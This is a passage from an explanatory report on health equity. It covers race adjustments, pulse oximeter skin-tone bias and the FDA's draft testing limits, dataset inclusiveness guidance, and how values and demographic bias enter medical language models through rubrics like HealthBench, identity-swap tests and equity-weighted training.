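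Often the best solution is to replace race with whatever it stands in for. Cystatin C depends less on muscle than creatinine does, so using it to estimate kidney function reduces the need to adjust for race. Transplanted kidneys from Black donors have poorer survival partly because of variants of the APOL1 gene, which are common in people of West African ancestry, and a test of the donor's DNA is more informative than the donor's race. Such tests cost money, and hospitals that serve poor patients may be the last to offer them. Where race stands in for the experience of racism, there is no laboratory test to replace it, though income, housing and exposure to pollution may capture some of that experience.

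A hospital that leaves race out of its models still needs race data to check their results. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare patients of different races with the same score only because the hospital had recorded patients' self-reported race. The kidney remedy also depends on recorded race. Poff describes race as the first criterion for restored waiting time, so a Black candidate listed as White would never be considered. The rules therefore require programmes to confirm each candidate's race, but the responsible committee declined to prescribe how, and commenters warned that careless checks could exclude people with several ethnic backgrounds.

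A hospital can keep race out of a model and still use it to audit the model, by storing it in a separate file that auditors can access. Patients may still worry about who else will see the file, and some will decline to give their race, which makes the results for small groups less reliable. But without such a file, the hospital cannot tell whether the model treats racial groups equally.

By contrast, Medicare, the US federal insurance programme that covers most Americans with kidney failure, recently removed the questions on race and ethnicity from the form that doctors complete for each new patient with the condition. The American Nephrology Nurses Association (2025) warned that researchers would lose the ability to detect inequities, and joined two other kidney organisations in asking for the questions back. Their letter, American Society of Nephrology's *Request to Reinstate Race and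 Ethnicity Data Collection*, gives examples of inequities that the form had revealed. In 2022, Black and Hispanic people under 65 with kidney failure were less likely than others to start dialysis at home, join the transplant list or receive a kidney, whatever insurance they had.

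## Inclusiveness in data, testing and access

A health system can fall short on inclusiveness by removing race from a medical form, because some groups can then no longer be identified in the data. But "inclusiveness" has at least four meanings: being represented in a model's training data, getting adequate results when the model is tested, being able to use the service, and having a say in its design. Each would lead to a different requirement for deaf patients in the nursing programme described earlier.

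| Meaning | Possible requirement for the nursing programme |
|---|---|
| Presence in the data | Deaf patients make up the same share of the training records as of the hospital's patients |
| Performance | The model flags at least 60% of the deaf patients who go on to have an unplanned admission |
| Access | Every deaf patient whom the model flags gets the offer by text message or through a sign language interpreter, not by phone |
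| A say in the design | Deaf patients sit on the committee that sets the threshold |

A service can meet one of these requirements and fail the others. Google trained a model to detect diabetic eye disease mainly on photographs from the US and India. In a 2019 test on images from Thailand's national screening programme, the model found more cases than the local graders, although its training data included no Thai patients. But access was a problem in Thai clinics. Emma Beede and colleagues reported in 2020 that the system had rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs there as too poor to read, often because nurses could not darken the room. Some of those patients then had to travel to a specialist.

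During the Covid-19 pandemic, NHS England supplied people at home with pulse oximeters, fingertip devices that estimate how much oxygen is in the blood. Access was good, but the devices missed low oxygen more often in patients with darker skin. The Navajo Nation chose to stay out of genetic data by declaring a moratorium on genetic research in 2002.

### What STANDING Together asks for

The most detailed guidance on presence in the data is a set of 29 recommendations called STANDING Together, which Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) published in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*. Eighteen of them are for curators, the people who assemble a dataset. Among other things, curators should

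- list the groups in the dataset, explain the categories, and name any group they know to be missing, with the reason,
- state whether patients reported their own characteristics, and how many entries read "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say",
- describe any merging of categories, such as combining several ethnic groups into one,
- report whether some groups have more missing data than others,
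- report any measurement that is less accurate in some groups, for which the pulse oximeter is their example.

The other 11 are for developers and anyone else who uses the data. They should decide in advance which groups matter for the product's intended use, including combinations such as older women, then test the model on each group and report what they did about any gaps.

The recommendations for curators concern disclosure, so a collection of chest X-rays with no women in it could comply fully if its curators documented the gap. Alderman and colleagues intend this, since they regard every dataset as limited and want the recommendations to prompt inquiry, not serve as a checklist. They leave regulators and funders to decide whether to make any of the recommendations compulsory. An auditor can easily check that the disclosures exist, but it is harder to find a missing group that the curators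 never noticed.

Participants had different degrees of influence over the final text. The team used a Delphi study, in which people vote on proposals by questionnaire, comment on them and vote again on revised versions. In the first online round, 194 people from 25 countries voted, but only 71 people voted in the third. Members of the public made up about 16% of the voters, and a committee of 12 patients and public representatives advised throughout. An item could be dropped in the online rounds only if at least 75% of voters wanted it removed, and none reached that threshold. The decisive vote took place at a two-day meeting in Birmingham in June 2023, where 26 people removed three items and added one.

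*Data Fit for Health Equity* overstates participation in the voting by saying it involved over 350 people from 58 countries. Those totals cover every kind of contribution, and the country count includes people who only looked at the drafts on the project's website.

### How pulse oximeters misread darker skin

A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger. Oxygen-rich blood absorbs the two differently from oxygen-poor blood, so the device can estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin in the arteries that is carrying oxygen. Measuring saturation directly requires a blood sample from an artery.

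Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs light. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* reports experiments on live pigs in which pigment made the red-light signal less sensitive to changes in oxygen. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, attribute the bias to the light sources in commercial devices, which emit a range of wavelengths, and propose single-wavelength sources. In a pilot study, *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, the bias was no longer evident with a laser device. If larger studies confirm this, better hardware will reduce the bias more than any change to the data.

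Skin tone has a small average effect on pulse oximeter readings. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five models from the NHS home scheme on 903 intensive care patients in England, deliberately including many with darker skin. They measured skin colour with an instrument and compared 11,018 readings with arterial blood samples. At the same true oxygen saturation, readings were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for a typical patient with dark skin than for one with light skin.

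But the scheme told patients to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below. When true saturation was 92% or less, the devices still read above 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of cases for patients with light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for those with dark skin, depending on the model. False alarms were rarer in patients with darker skin.

A small bias matters this much because many readings lie close to the threshold. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 91%, and the device's random errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points. Without bias, the device will read above 94% about 7% of the time. With an upward bias of one point, that rises to 16%.

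*Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures* (2026) also found that oximeters missed low oxygen saturation more often in people with dark skin. Readings were at least 90% when true saturation was below 90% in 6.6% of observations in people with light skin, 6.2% in those with medium skin and 18.9% in those with dark skin. However, *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit* did not demonstrate a skin-tone bias in the three oximeters it tested, and found that random error, low saturation and old age were bigger problems. Its estimates for skin tone were too uncertain to rule out a small effect like the one Martin and colleagues found.

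Subtracting a point from every Black patient's pulse oximeter reading would still leave detection of low blood oxygen unequal. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) shows that the spread of the readings differs between racial groups, as well as the average error. Race is also a poor guide to skin colour, but *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites* points out that hospitals do not routinely measure or record skin colour.

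### From the device to the model

Any model that uses pulse oximeter readings also takes in their errors. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review, warns that in models that predict sepsis, these errors can make early detection less equal. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict whether intensive care patients were recorded as Black or White, using 844 patients from each group matched on age, sex, diagnosis and severity. The AUC was 0.72 with heart rate, breathing rate and pulse oximeter readings, but 0.60 when oxygen was measured from an artery instead. Most of the racial information in the oxygen data therefore seems to come from the device rather than the patients' blood.

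Diagnoses can go wrong in the same way. Sleep clinics often use a drop in oxygen to decide whether a pause in breathing counts towards sleep apnea. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that this method identified roughly 20% fewer of the pauses visible in airflow measurements in Black participants than in White participants. A model trained on the resulting diagnoses would reproduce the undercount, and testing it against those same diagnoses would not reveal the problem, as with the cost score.

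### The FDA's draft limits

In 2013 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale, recommended testing oximeters on at least ten healthy adults, of whom two or 15%, whichever was more, should have "darkly pigmented" skin. The guidance did not define that term and was not binding. According to Sleep Review, only a quarter of clearance summaries since 2016 mention race, ethnicity or skin colour.

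FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft issued on 7 January, goes much further. It recommends testing at least 150 healthy adults and collecting at least 3,000 pairs of oximeter and arterial measurements. Researchers lower the volunteers' oxygen saturation to about 70% in a laboratory. They also match each volunteer's forehead to the Monk Skin Tone scale, a chart of ten colours, and at least 25% of volunteers should fall into each of three bands (1–4, 5–7 and 8–10).

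Because people judge colours differently, the draft adds an instrument reading, the individual typology angle:

ITA = arctan((*L** − 50) / *b**) × 180/π

Here *L** is the skin's lightness and *b** its yellowness. Martin and colleagues classify skin with an angle above 41° as light or very light and skin with an angle below −30° as dark. At least half of the volunteers in the FDA's darkest band should have an angle of −50° or lower.

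A device should then pass three tests, each with statistical confidence:

- The overall error is below 3 percentage points. This is a root mean square, the square root of the average squared difference between the reading and the true value.
- The average error differs between any two skin-tone bands by less than 3.5 points when true saturation is 70% to 85%, and by less than 1.5 points when it is higher.
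- The average error stays within the same limits across a 100-degree change in the skin's angle at the sensor.

A device could meet these testable requirements and still work much less well for patients with dark skin. For example, an oximeter with a random error of two points and a one-point bias in dark skin has a root mean square error of √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2 points, for those patients. The gap between groups is one point, so the device is within every limit, but it would miss a true saturation of 91% more than twice as often in patients with dark skin as in other patients. Martin and colleagues raise the same objection. The 1.5-point limit is at the upper end of the differences they measured, and those differences were enough to produce large gaps in missed cases, so they suggest considering stricter limits.

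A limit on missed cases would be closer to what matters to patients, but it would require many more readings near the threshold. The FDA would also have to choose one threshold, although doctors use several.

### Status and criticisms of the draft

FDA has not finalized its draft guidance on oximeters, and its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists the guidance only as "under construction". On 1 October 2026 the agency made finishing it a second-tier priority for the following twelve months, which means it will publish the final version if resources permit (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Until then the 2013 guidance remains in place, and even the final version will not be binding.

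In a 2025 article reproduced in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, Michael Lipnick, who works at an oximeter-testing laboratory in San Francisco, and several colleagues called the draft a significant improvement but warned that a fixed sample of 150 could backfire. Few laboratories can run such studies, so perhaps only one or two manufacturers could comply soon. Prices might then rise, and some patients would lose access to oximeters. Lipnick and his colleagues suggested letting manufacturers justify smaller samples for more consistent devices.

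They also think the draft is too lax in other ways. Only 12.5% of the volunteers, or 19 out of 150, need to have skin that an instrument would class as very dark. The limits on bias are based on preliminary data from one or two oximeters. Manufacturers may still warm volunteers' hands, which improves blood flow and may hide differences between skin colours. The volunteers are healthy, while the patients who most need an accurate reading often have poor circulation.

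The FDA's draft also recommends excluding volunteers with uneven skin tone on the forehead or at the sensor from the sample, which would rule out many people with vitiligo, a condition that causes pale patches. For children under 12, it calls only for additional readings from patients who are already having arterial blood taken.

Most of the world's patients have less protection than this. According to Martin and colleagues, the international standard for oximeters requires testing on only ten volunteers and has no rule about skin colour, although a revision is under way. *Reducing global inequities in medical oxygen access*, the report of a Lancet Global Health commission, finds that poorer countries are under-represented on the bodies that write such standards. It quotes a nurse in an Ethiopian neonatal unit saying that the oximeter probes "don't fit the newborns". If the designers had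 asked staff in that unit, they would probably have heard about the problem early.

### Patients whom standard categories miss

Developers most often test for differences by age, sex and race, but many patients are disadvantaged for other reasons, such as language. In 2021 Breena Taira and colleagues found that Google Translate kept the meaning of 94% of emergency department instructions in Spanish but only 55% in Armenian. In 2024 Ryan Brewster and colleagues compared professional translations of children's discharge instructions with versions from ChatGPT and Google Translate. The software did about as well as the professional translators in Spanish and Portuguese but made more potentially harmful errors in Haitian Creole. Newer models may do better, but a hospital that tests its software only in Spanish would not learn how well it works in other languages.

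Disability is harder to test because it covers so many different needs. A wheelchair user, a blind person and someone with slurred speech may have nothing in common that a model could learn from. Data about an individual can help more than data about disabled people as a group. In 2022 Jimmy Tobin and Katrin Tomanek of Google adapted speech recognition to each of 195 people with impaired speech. With three to four minutes of each person's recordings, the software was accurate enough for 63% of them to control devices at home. With 18 to 20 minutes, that rose to 79%.

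Patients with little digital access cannot use an online service, so they are also missing from its data. At a large Philadelphia health system early in the pandemic, Lauren Eberly and colleagues found that older patients and those who preferred a language other than English were less likely to complete a remote appointment. Among patients who completed one, Black patients and poorer patients were less likely to use video. A model trained on video appointments would therefore learn mostly from younger and richer patients.

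Testing each characteristic separately can miss a model's poor performance for people who belong to several small groups. If a model's sensitivity is 90% for Black men and White women but 70% for Black women and White men, and all four groups have equal numbers of ill people, its sensitivity is 80% for men, for women, for Black patients and for White patients. Tests by sex or race alone would therefore show no difference. Souligne and Subbian give the example of low-income Black women, whom a model may fail even though its results are balanced by race. Developers can test combinations of characteristics, but six ethnic groups, two sexes, four age bands and three income levels make 144 combinations, most with too few patients for a reliable result.

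Researchers often leave out groups with few patients. Velichkovska and colleagues excluded Asian American and Native American patients from their study of racial bias because they had only 177 and 84, respectively.

Missing demographic data can also make a model look fairer than it is. Even in the careful study by Martin and colleagues, 166 of the 903 patients had no usable record of ethnicity. These gaps are seldom random, since staff are less likely to ask patients who arrive unconscious or speak another language. Suppose 100 patients from a minority group are ill, and the hospital has recorded the ethnicity of 60. The model finds 48 of those 60, but only 20 of the other 40. A subgroup evaluation would include only the 60 recorded patients and give a sensitivity of 80%, but the true sensitivity across all 100 is 68%.

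### When more data on a group helps it

More data on a group sometimes makes a model work better for that group, as calls for inclusive data usually assume. Jie Cao and colleagues (2022) rebuilt a model that predicts acute kidney injury. Its training data came from US veterans, 94% of them men, and it worked less well for women. Updating it with records from a hospital with similar numbers of men and women largely closed the gap at that hospital. But among veterans its predictions were still worse for women, so the shortage of women in the data did not fully explain the gap.

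More data does not help if it contains the same error. Another million oximeter readings from Black patients would only teach a model the device's bias more precisely. Correcting that bias requires arterial measurements or readings from a better oximeter.

Privacy is a second objection. Members of smaller groups are easier to identify, and Alderman and colleagues note that in some countries a record of someone's sexual orientation could lead to prison or execution. They advise curators to publish only group totals where individual data would put people at risk. This protects patients but prevents others from using the dataset to check a model's results for the group. The danger also exists outside authoritarian states. In June 2025 the US government gave immigration officials personal data on millions of people enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.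 An immigrant who heard about this could reasonably refuse to answer a hospital's questions about origin or language, even if the hospital wanted the answers for a fairness audit.

Even a sincere attempt to correct a bias can exploit people. In 2019 the New York Daily News reported that contractors collecting face scans for Google, which wanted its phones to recognise darker skin, had offered homeless Black people in Atlanta $5 gift cards. Google suspended the work. The FDA's draft raises a milder form of this concern because it would increase the minimum number of volunteers with dark skin from two to 38 per study. These volunteers would breathe low-oxygen air with a tube in an artery, and if the critics are right about prices, people like them may be less able to afford the improved device. Fair payment and a commitment on price would address much of this concern.

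Indigenous peoples have raised a different objection, about who has authority over how their samples and data are used. From 1990, researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai Tribe, many of whom believed it was for research on diabetes. Scientists also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancestral migrations. The university settled with the tribe in 2010, paying $700,000 and returning the remaining samples.

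STANDING Together would require curators to state what people were told about the use of their data, which might have exposed the problem. But it treats consent mainly as a matter for individuals, while research on migration or inbreeding affects a whole tribe, including members who never gave blood. It also encourages curators to consider the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, although easy reuse harmed the Havasupai. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) to supplement FAIR. In practice, authority to control means a tribe can refuse a new use of its data even if every donor has agreed to it.

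Collective control also has drawbacks. Tribal leaders may turn down research that some members want, and many Indigenous people live in cities, where it may be unclear who can speak for them. Withholding a group's data also makes it harder to find out whether a model works for its members.

A group can sometimes avoid that trade-off by building the system itself. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked speakers of Māori to record phrases and collected about 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build speech recognition software and has kept control of them, licensing them only for uses that benefit Māori.

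## Values in medical language models

Te Hiku Media could decide what its software was for because it built the software itself. Most hospitals and patients use language models trained by a few large companies, and those companies make many value judgments before any patient uses the models.

### Why free text has no threshold

The hospital in the nursing example could find more of the patients who needed help by lowering one threshold, and could calculate the effect beforehand. A language model has no such threshold. It builds an answer by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece of text. If a man asks whether to see a doctor about chest pain that has stopped, how urgent the answer sounds depends on which risk it mentions first, whether it includes a question about his age, and whether "see a doctor" is followed by "now" or "if it returns". Developers can adjust how much the wording varies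 between attempts, but that setting does not control how cautious the advice is.

A hospital can restrict a language model to a fixed list of answers, such as the five urgency levels that emergency departments use. Researchers can then count its errors as they would for a risk score. But the count covers only that task, and the same model may advise another patient on whether to continue chemotherapy, a question for which no record contains the right answer.

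### How values get into a model

A model first learns from an enormous amount of text, some of it written by prejudiced people. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites an experiment in which half of the White trainee doctors believed falsehoods about how Black and White bodies differ. GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended different pain treatment depending on race and gender. Both models predate the training that developers now use to shape behaviour, so a model can learn a disparity from text alone. In 2023 Jesutofunmi Omiye and colleagues found that four commercial models still repeated debunked race-based medicine.

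Next, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses this feedback to train the model to produce the kind they prefer. If the raters prefer caution, the model will send more users to a doctor, which suits people with good insurance better than people who have to pay for the visit themselves. Some developers have another AI model compare the answers, guided by written principles, which gives more influence to whoever wrote the principles.

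Many developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI calls its Model Spec a "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganised the rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness, which means that models should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets, and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what that is.

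Suppose a man with advanced cancer asks for help telling his doctors that he wants to stop chemotherapy. Agency and faithfulness favour helping him, while harm minimization might favour asking whether he has understood the alternatives. OpenAI reasons that capable models need judgment where their instructions don't cover a case, so the outcome depends on how training has shaped that judgment. An auditor could not test any of the five values as a requirement as it stands. Equity is not among them, though one could derive it from care or harm minimization. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* that Anthropic's equivalent document mentions "equal and fair treatment of all individuals". However, the document lists this alongside autonomy, wellbeing and protection from harm, which can all conflict with it. Governments may also want to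 influence models' values, as with the US federal rules on ideological neutrality.

The deployer then adds its own instructions, which can change the model's advice without altering the model itself. The model receives them before each conversation, and the patient usually does not see them. A clinic might ask for plain language and a reminder that interpreters are free. An insurer could ask the model to suggest the cheapest treatment first.

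### HealthBench: clinical judgment as points

Values can also enter medical language models through grading rubrics. Developers use rubrics to decide whether a model is good enough, and can also use them in training to reward a model for scoring well. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 grading criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries.

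Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to a public version of the test, illustrates the scoring with the example of a woman with type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants her to start insulin, but she is afraid of needles and low blood sugar.

| Criterion | Points if the answer meets it |
|---|---|
| Explains why a patient would need insulin | 5 |
| Gives instructions for monitoring safety | 7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 |
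| Recommends consulting a professional about the dose | 4 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 |
| Is too technical | −2 |

A second language model grades the answer. For the third criterion, it reads the conversation and the answer and checks whether the answer addresses her fear of needles. An answer that mentions that modern insulin pens have very fine needles earns all six points. The score is the points earned divided by the 22 positive points available, so an answer that earns all the other points but ignores her fear gets 16/22, or 73%.

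These points are value judgments. Under this rubric, an otherwise perfect answer scores almost the same whether it leaves out monitoring (68%) or invents a clinical fact (64%). Another doctor might fail any answer that contains an invented fact. Patients could argue about each of the six published weights in the US lung score, but HealthBench has tens of thousands of weights, and hardly anyone outside OpenAI is likely to have read them all.

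The mix of criteria in HealthBench also affects scores, with completeness accounting for 39% of the criteria and communication for 8%. Doctors writing without AI scored only 13%, perhaps partly because busy people write short answers. An average can also hide rare, dangerous failures. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that performance on HealthBench fell by a third when measured by the worst case.

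The choice of grader also adds uncertainty. OpenAI graded responses with its GPT-4.1 model, while Inspect Evals used a smaller model on a sample of 250 conversations. On the part of the test limited to behaviours that physicians agreed were important, OpenAI's o1 model had an error rate of 20% in the Inspect Evals run and 8% in OpenAI's. The small sample cannot explain a gap of that size.

In April 2026 OpenAI followed HealthBench with *HealthBench Professional*, which covers questions about patient care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Three or more physicians wrote and revised the rubric for each example. OpenAI chose examples difficult for its current models, so a low score does not mean a model usually fails at ordinary work.

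### Changing only the patient's identity

Researchers test whether a model gives different patients the same answer by sending it the same case repeatedly and changing only the description of the patient. A rubric score for one conversation does not show whether another patient would have received the same answer.

Mahmud Omar and colleagues published the largest such test in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, they gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations on triage, tests, treatment and mental health. They compared the results with doctors' judgments and with each model's answer when the case included no background.

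Models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that for some LGBTQIA+ groups, models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated. Models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as rich, and often recommended basic tests or none for those described as having low or middle incomes. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that prompting reduced the bias in 67% of cases for GPT-4o, one of the models.

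Newer models differ in how consistently they rate urgency when a patient's gender and first name change. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested five models, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash, on records from a Boston emergency department. They made 9,346 pairs of cases that differed only in those two details. The most consistent model assigned different urgency levels in 9.9% of pairs, while the least consistent, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, did so in 43.8%.

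The direction of the changes matters as well as their number. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the woman the less urgent level about twice as often as the man (2.15 to 1), and Gemini's ratio was 1.34 to 1. Nemotron's ratio was nearly balanced at 0.92 to 1, so it was erratic for both sexes but hardly biased against women. DeepSeek's levels matched actual hospital admissions about equally well for both sexes, so it would have looked fair by that measure. A model can be equally well calibrated for both sexes and still treat matched patients differently, just as a risk score can meet one fairness metric and fail another.

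Removing name, age and gender reduced Gemini's rate of changed answers from 11.7% to 0.5% and barely reduced its agreement with human triage. It also removed DeepSeek's bias against women, but a ratio of 1.25 to 1 remained when the researchers put age back. Asking the models to reason step by step made all five agree less with human triage and four of them change their answers more often.

Models are partly random, so they sometimes give different answers to the same case. Young and Matthews cite a study in which one clinical AI agent changed its action in 8.7% of repeated runs. The rate was 2.2% for decisions about intensive care and 17.9% for caution over controlled drugs, which include opioids. If a model changes 18% of its opioid decisions by chance, finding that 20% change when the patient's race is changed is weak evidence of bias.

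Their pain study, published in November 2026, tested 17 models, some with several settings, on six invented cases and 50 written by clinicians. The researchers stated the patient's race and sex in some versions and implied them with a name in others, because models might avoid bias only when race is explicit. None of the 1,386 comparisons in the main panel showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Pain ratings for different groups were equivalent to within one point out of ten. The evidence on opioids is weaker, because the first part of the study could not exclude gaps of about 20 percentage points.

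Differences between models were far larger. The same White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. Even if a model passes a test for racial bias, a hospital that chooses it over another could therefore be making a major decision about how to balance pain relief against the risk of addiction.

The contrast with the 2025 results probably has several causes. The models are newer and the tasks narrower, and the pain study did not vary income, housing or sexuality. Young and Matthews describe another triage study that found harmful changes when a patient had a psychiatric history, was homeless or used drugs, but not when race, language or insurance changed. Developers may have trained models to be careful about race but not equally careful about poverty and stigma. Wording can matter too. MIT News describes a study in which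 realistic non-clinical changes to a patient's message were more likely to alter treatment advice for women, and more women were wrongly advised not to seek care. Most of the models in these tests date from 2025, so a hospital buying one now would need to test it again.

### When a different answer is good medicine

Some differences in a model's answers for different patients are correct. A woman of childbearing age with abdominal pain usually needs a pregnancy test, and a man does not. A doctor should consider where a patient who sleeps outdoors can keep his insulin cool. A test that counted every difference as bias would penalise these answers, so Young and Matthews left obstetric cases out of their triage study and did not pair 22 others tied to the patient's sex.

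*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of medical language models, objects only to "unjustified diagnostic or treatment shifts" when the clinical evidence is the same. Applying this standard requires deciding what would justify a shift. A reasonable test is whether a patient characteristic changes the chance that the patient has a disease or that a treatment will work, and whether the advice changes in proportion to that difference. It also helps to consider whether a direct question could replace a guess based on the characteristic.

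By this test, the extra mental health assessments look like bias. A 2008 review by Michael King and colleagues found that depression and anxiety were at least one and a half times as common among lesbian, gay and bisexual people as among others. That difference might justify a question about mood, but not six or seven times as many assessments. The income gap in scans is harder to defend, since a patient's income has no bearing on whether a head injury has caused bleeding. A doctor may reasonably discuss the price of a scan with someone who cannot afford it, but if a model leaves the scan out of its advice, the patient loses the choice without knowing it.

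Real demographic differences in disease can also turn into stereotypes. Travis Zack and colleagues found that when GPT-4 wrote example cases for teaching, the patients' demographics did not match those of people who actually have each disease. A student who saw only such cases might overlook a disease in a patient unlike those in the examples.

### How models choose in clinical dilemmas

Identity-swap tests check for differences that should not exist, but in many clinical decisions competent doctors disagree because they weigh values differently. In *The Human Values Project* (2025), Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School called for an international effort to record how professionals and lay people make such decisions, beginning with triage. He also co-authored the study by Chandak and colleagues, which tested models on 50 dilemmas.

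Each dilemma offers two medically reasonable options that favour different values. In one, the choice is between holding a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will and letting them leave. Holding the patient serves beneficence (doing good) and nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), but violates autonomy and, according to the study's annotations, justice. A language model drafted the cases, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 candidates. Twelve models then answered each case ten times, and 25 US physicians answered each case once.

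A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. The doctors often disagreed with each other, and in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70% of them chose the same option. Models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the doctors most. Nobody asked the same doctor ten times, so this does not show that a model is more rigid than a doctor. But patients who all used one model would mostly hear the same opinion, rather than the range they would hear from 25 doctors.

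To estimate priorities, the researchers fitted this equation to each decision-maker's choices:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁Δ₁ + *w*₂Δ₂ + *w*₃Δ₃ + *w*₄Δ₄

Here *p* is the share of times the decision-maker chose the first option. Each Δ, from −2 to 2, measures how much better the first option serves one of the four values than the second does. The weights *w* show how strongly each value affects the choice, and the researchers converted them into percentages. Autonomy's weight was 43.7% for the doctors as a group. Eight of the 12 models were no further from the group than individual doctors were. For the other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, autonomy's weight was only 6% to 13%.

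The percentages are less reliable than the comparison between models and doctors. When other physicians relabelled which values each option served, only six of the 12 models kept the same top value, but largely the same models remained closest to and furthest from the doctors. The doctors were volunteers, mainly from academic centres. One of the outliers was a model from OpenAI, which partly funded the study.

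Rewording had little effect. Even when the researchers replaced all the words in the value-laden sentences, the three models tested this way changed fewer than 9% of their decisions, compared with 3% when the researchers repeated the question unchanged. Reversing the values at stake changed 23% of decisions. When the prompt no longer required a choice, the models still recommended one option about 99% of the time. Their explanations usually mentioned values on both sides, so a patient may read a balanced discussion without realising that the conclusion hardly ever varies.

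It is less clear whether a deployer can deliberately give a model different priorities. Chandak and colleagues did not test this, but they cite evidence that such steering has been limited so far. In the triage study, prompts changed the results greatly but did not always improve them.

### EQPO: training for equity

A developer can also try to build equity into training. Dai, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *EQPO*, adapted a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) for models that read medical images and explain their diagnosis in words. EQPO adds the third and fourth of these steps and rescales the result in the fifth:

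1. The model writes ten answers about the same image. A correct diagnosis earns 1 and a wrong one 0.
2. The software compares each answer with the other attempts by subtracting the average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If two of the ten are right, each right answer scores +2 and each wrong one −0.5. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely.
3. The software sorts the images by dataset and by the patient's age or sex. If those details are missing, it groups images on which the model's ten attempts had similar results.
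4. It divides each score by √*N* × *r*, where *N* is the number of images in the patient's group and *r* is the average reward there. It does the same for the dataset. Small groups and groups with poor results therefore count for more.
5. It rescales all the scores so that the total amount of learning stays about the same.

If a dataset has 100 images of older patients and 10,000 of younger ones, and the model does equally well on both, the older group supplies about 1% of the training signal under GRPO and about 9% under EQPO. EQPO's weights resemble the equity weights used in sharing care, except that being "worse off" here means getting less accurate diagnoses, not being in worse health. The method cannot help with the hardest images, where all ten answers are wrong, because those answers all score zero in step 2 and multiplying zero by a larger weight still gives zero.

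Dai and colleagues trained models on seven public image collections. The table compares EQPO with GRPO on two of them and gives the gaps between the best- and worst-served groups in percentage points.

| | QoQ-Med3, GRPO | QoQ-Med3, EQPO | MedGemma, GRPO | MedGemma, EQPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.6% | 78.7% | 80.0% | 81.8% |
| Gap in sensitivity | 10.4 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| Gap in positive predictive value | 16.6 | 22.7 | 22.4 | 11.7 |

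Accuracy rose in both models, but a different gap narrowed in each. EQPO nearly halved the sensitivity gap in QoQ-Med3 but made the reliability of its positive results less equal across groups. In MedGemma it did roughly the reverse. A developer who reported only one of these metrics could present either model as a success or a failure, depending on the metric chosen.

MedGemma's results improved for 25 of 33 patient groups. In one collection of skin images, however, the gap between two age groups narrowed partly because results worsened for the younger group. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, rose from 0.22 to 0.31 for patients aged 51 to 75 but fell from 0.38 to 0.30 for those aged 18 to 25.

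Dai and colleagues acknowledge that equal diagnostic performance does not guarantee equal treatment or health. When demographic details are missing, the groups the software finds may reflect the type of scanner or the hospital rather than demographics. They have tested the method only on images and describe it as a research prototype. The method also needs a correct answer to reward, so it cannot help with the chemotherapy question.

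### Whose values should a model apply?

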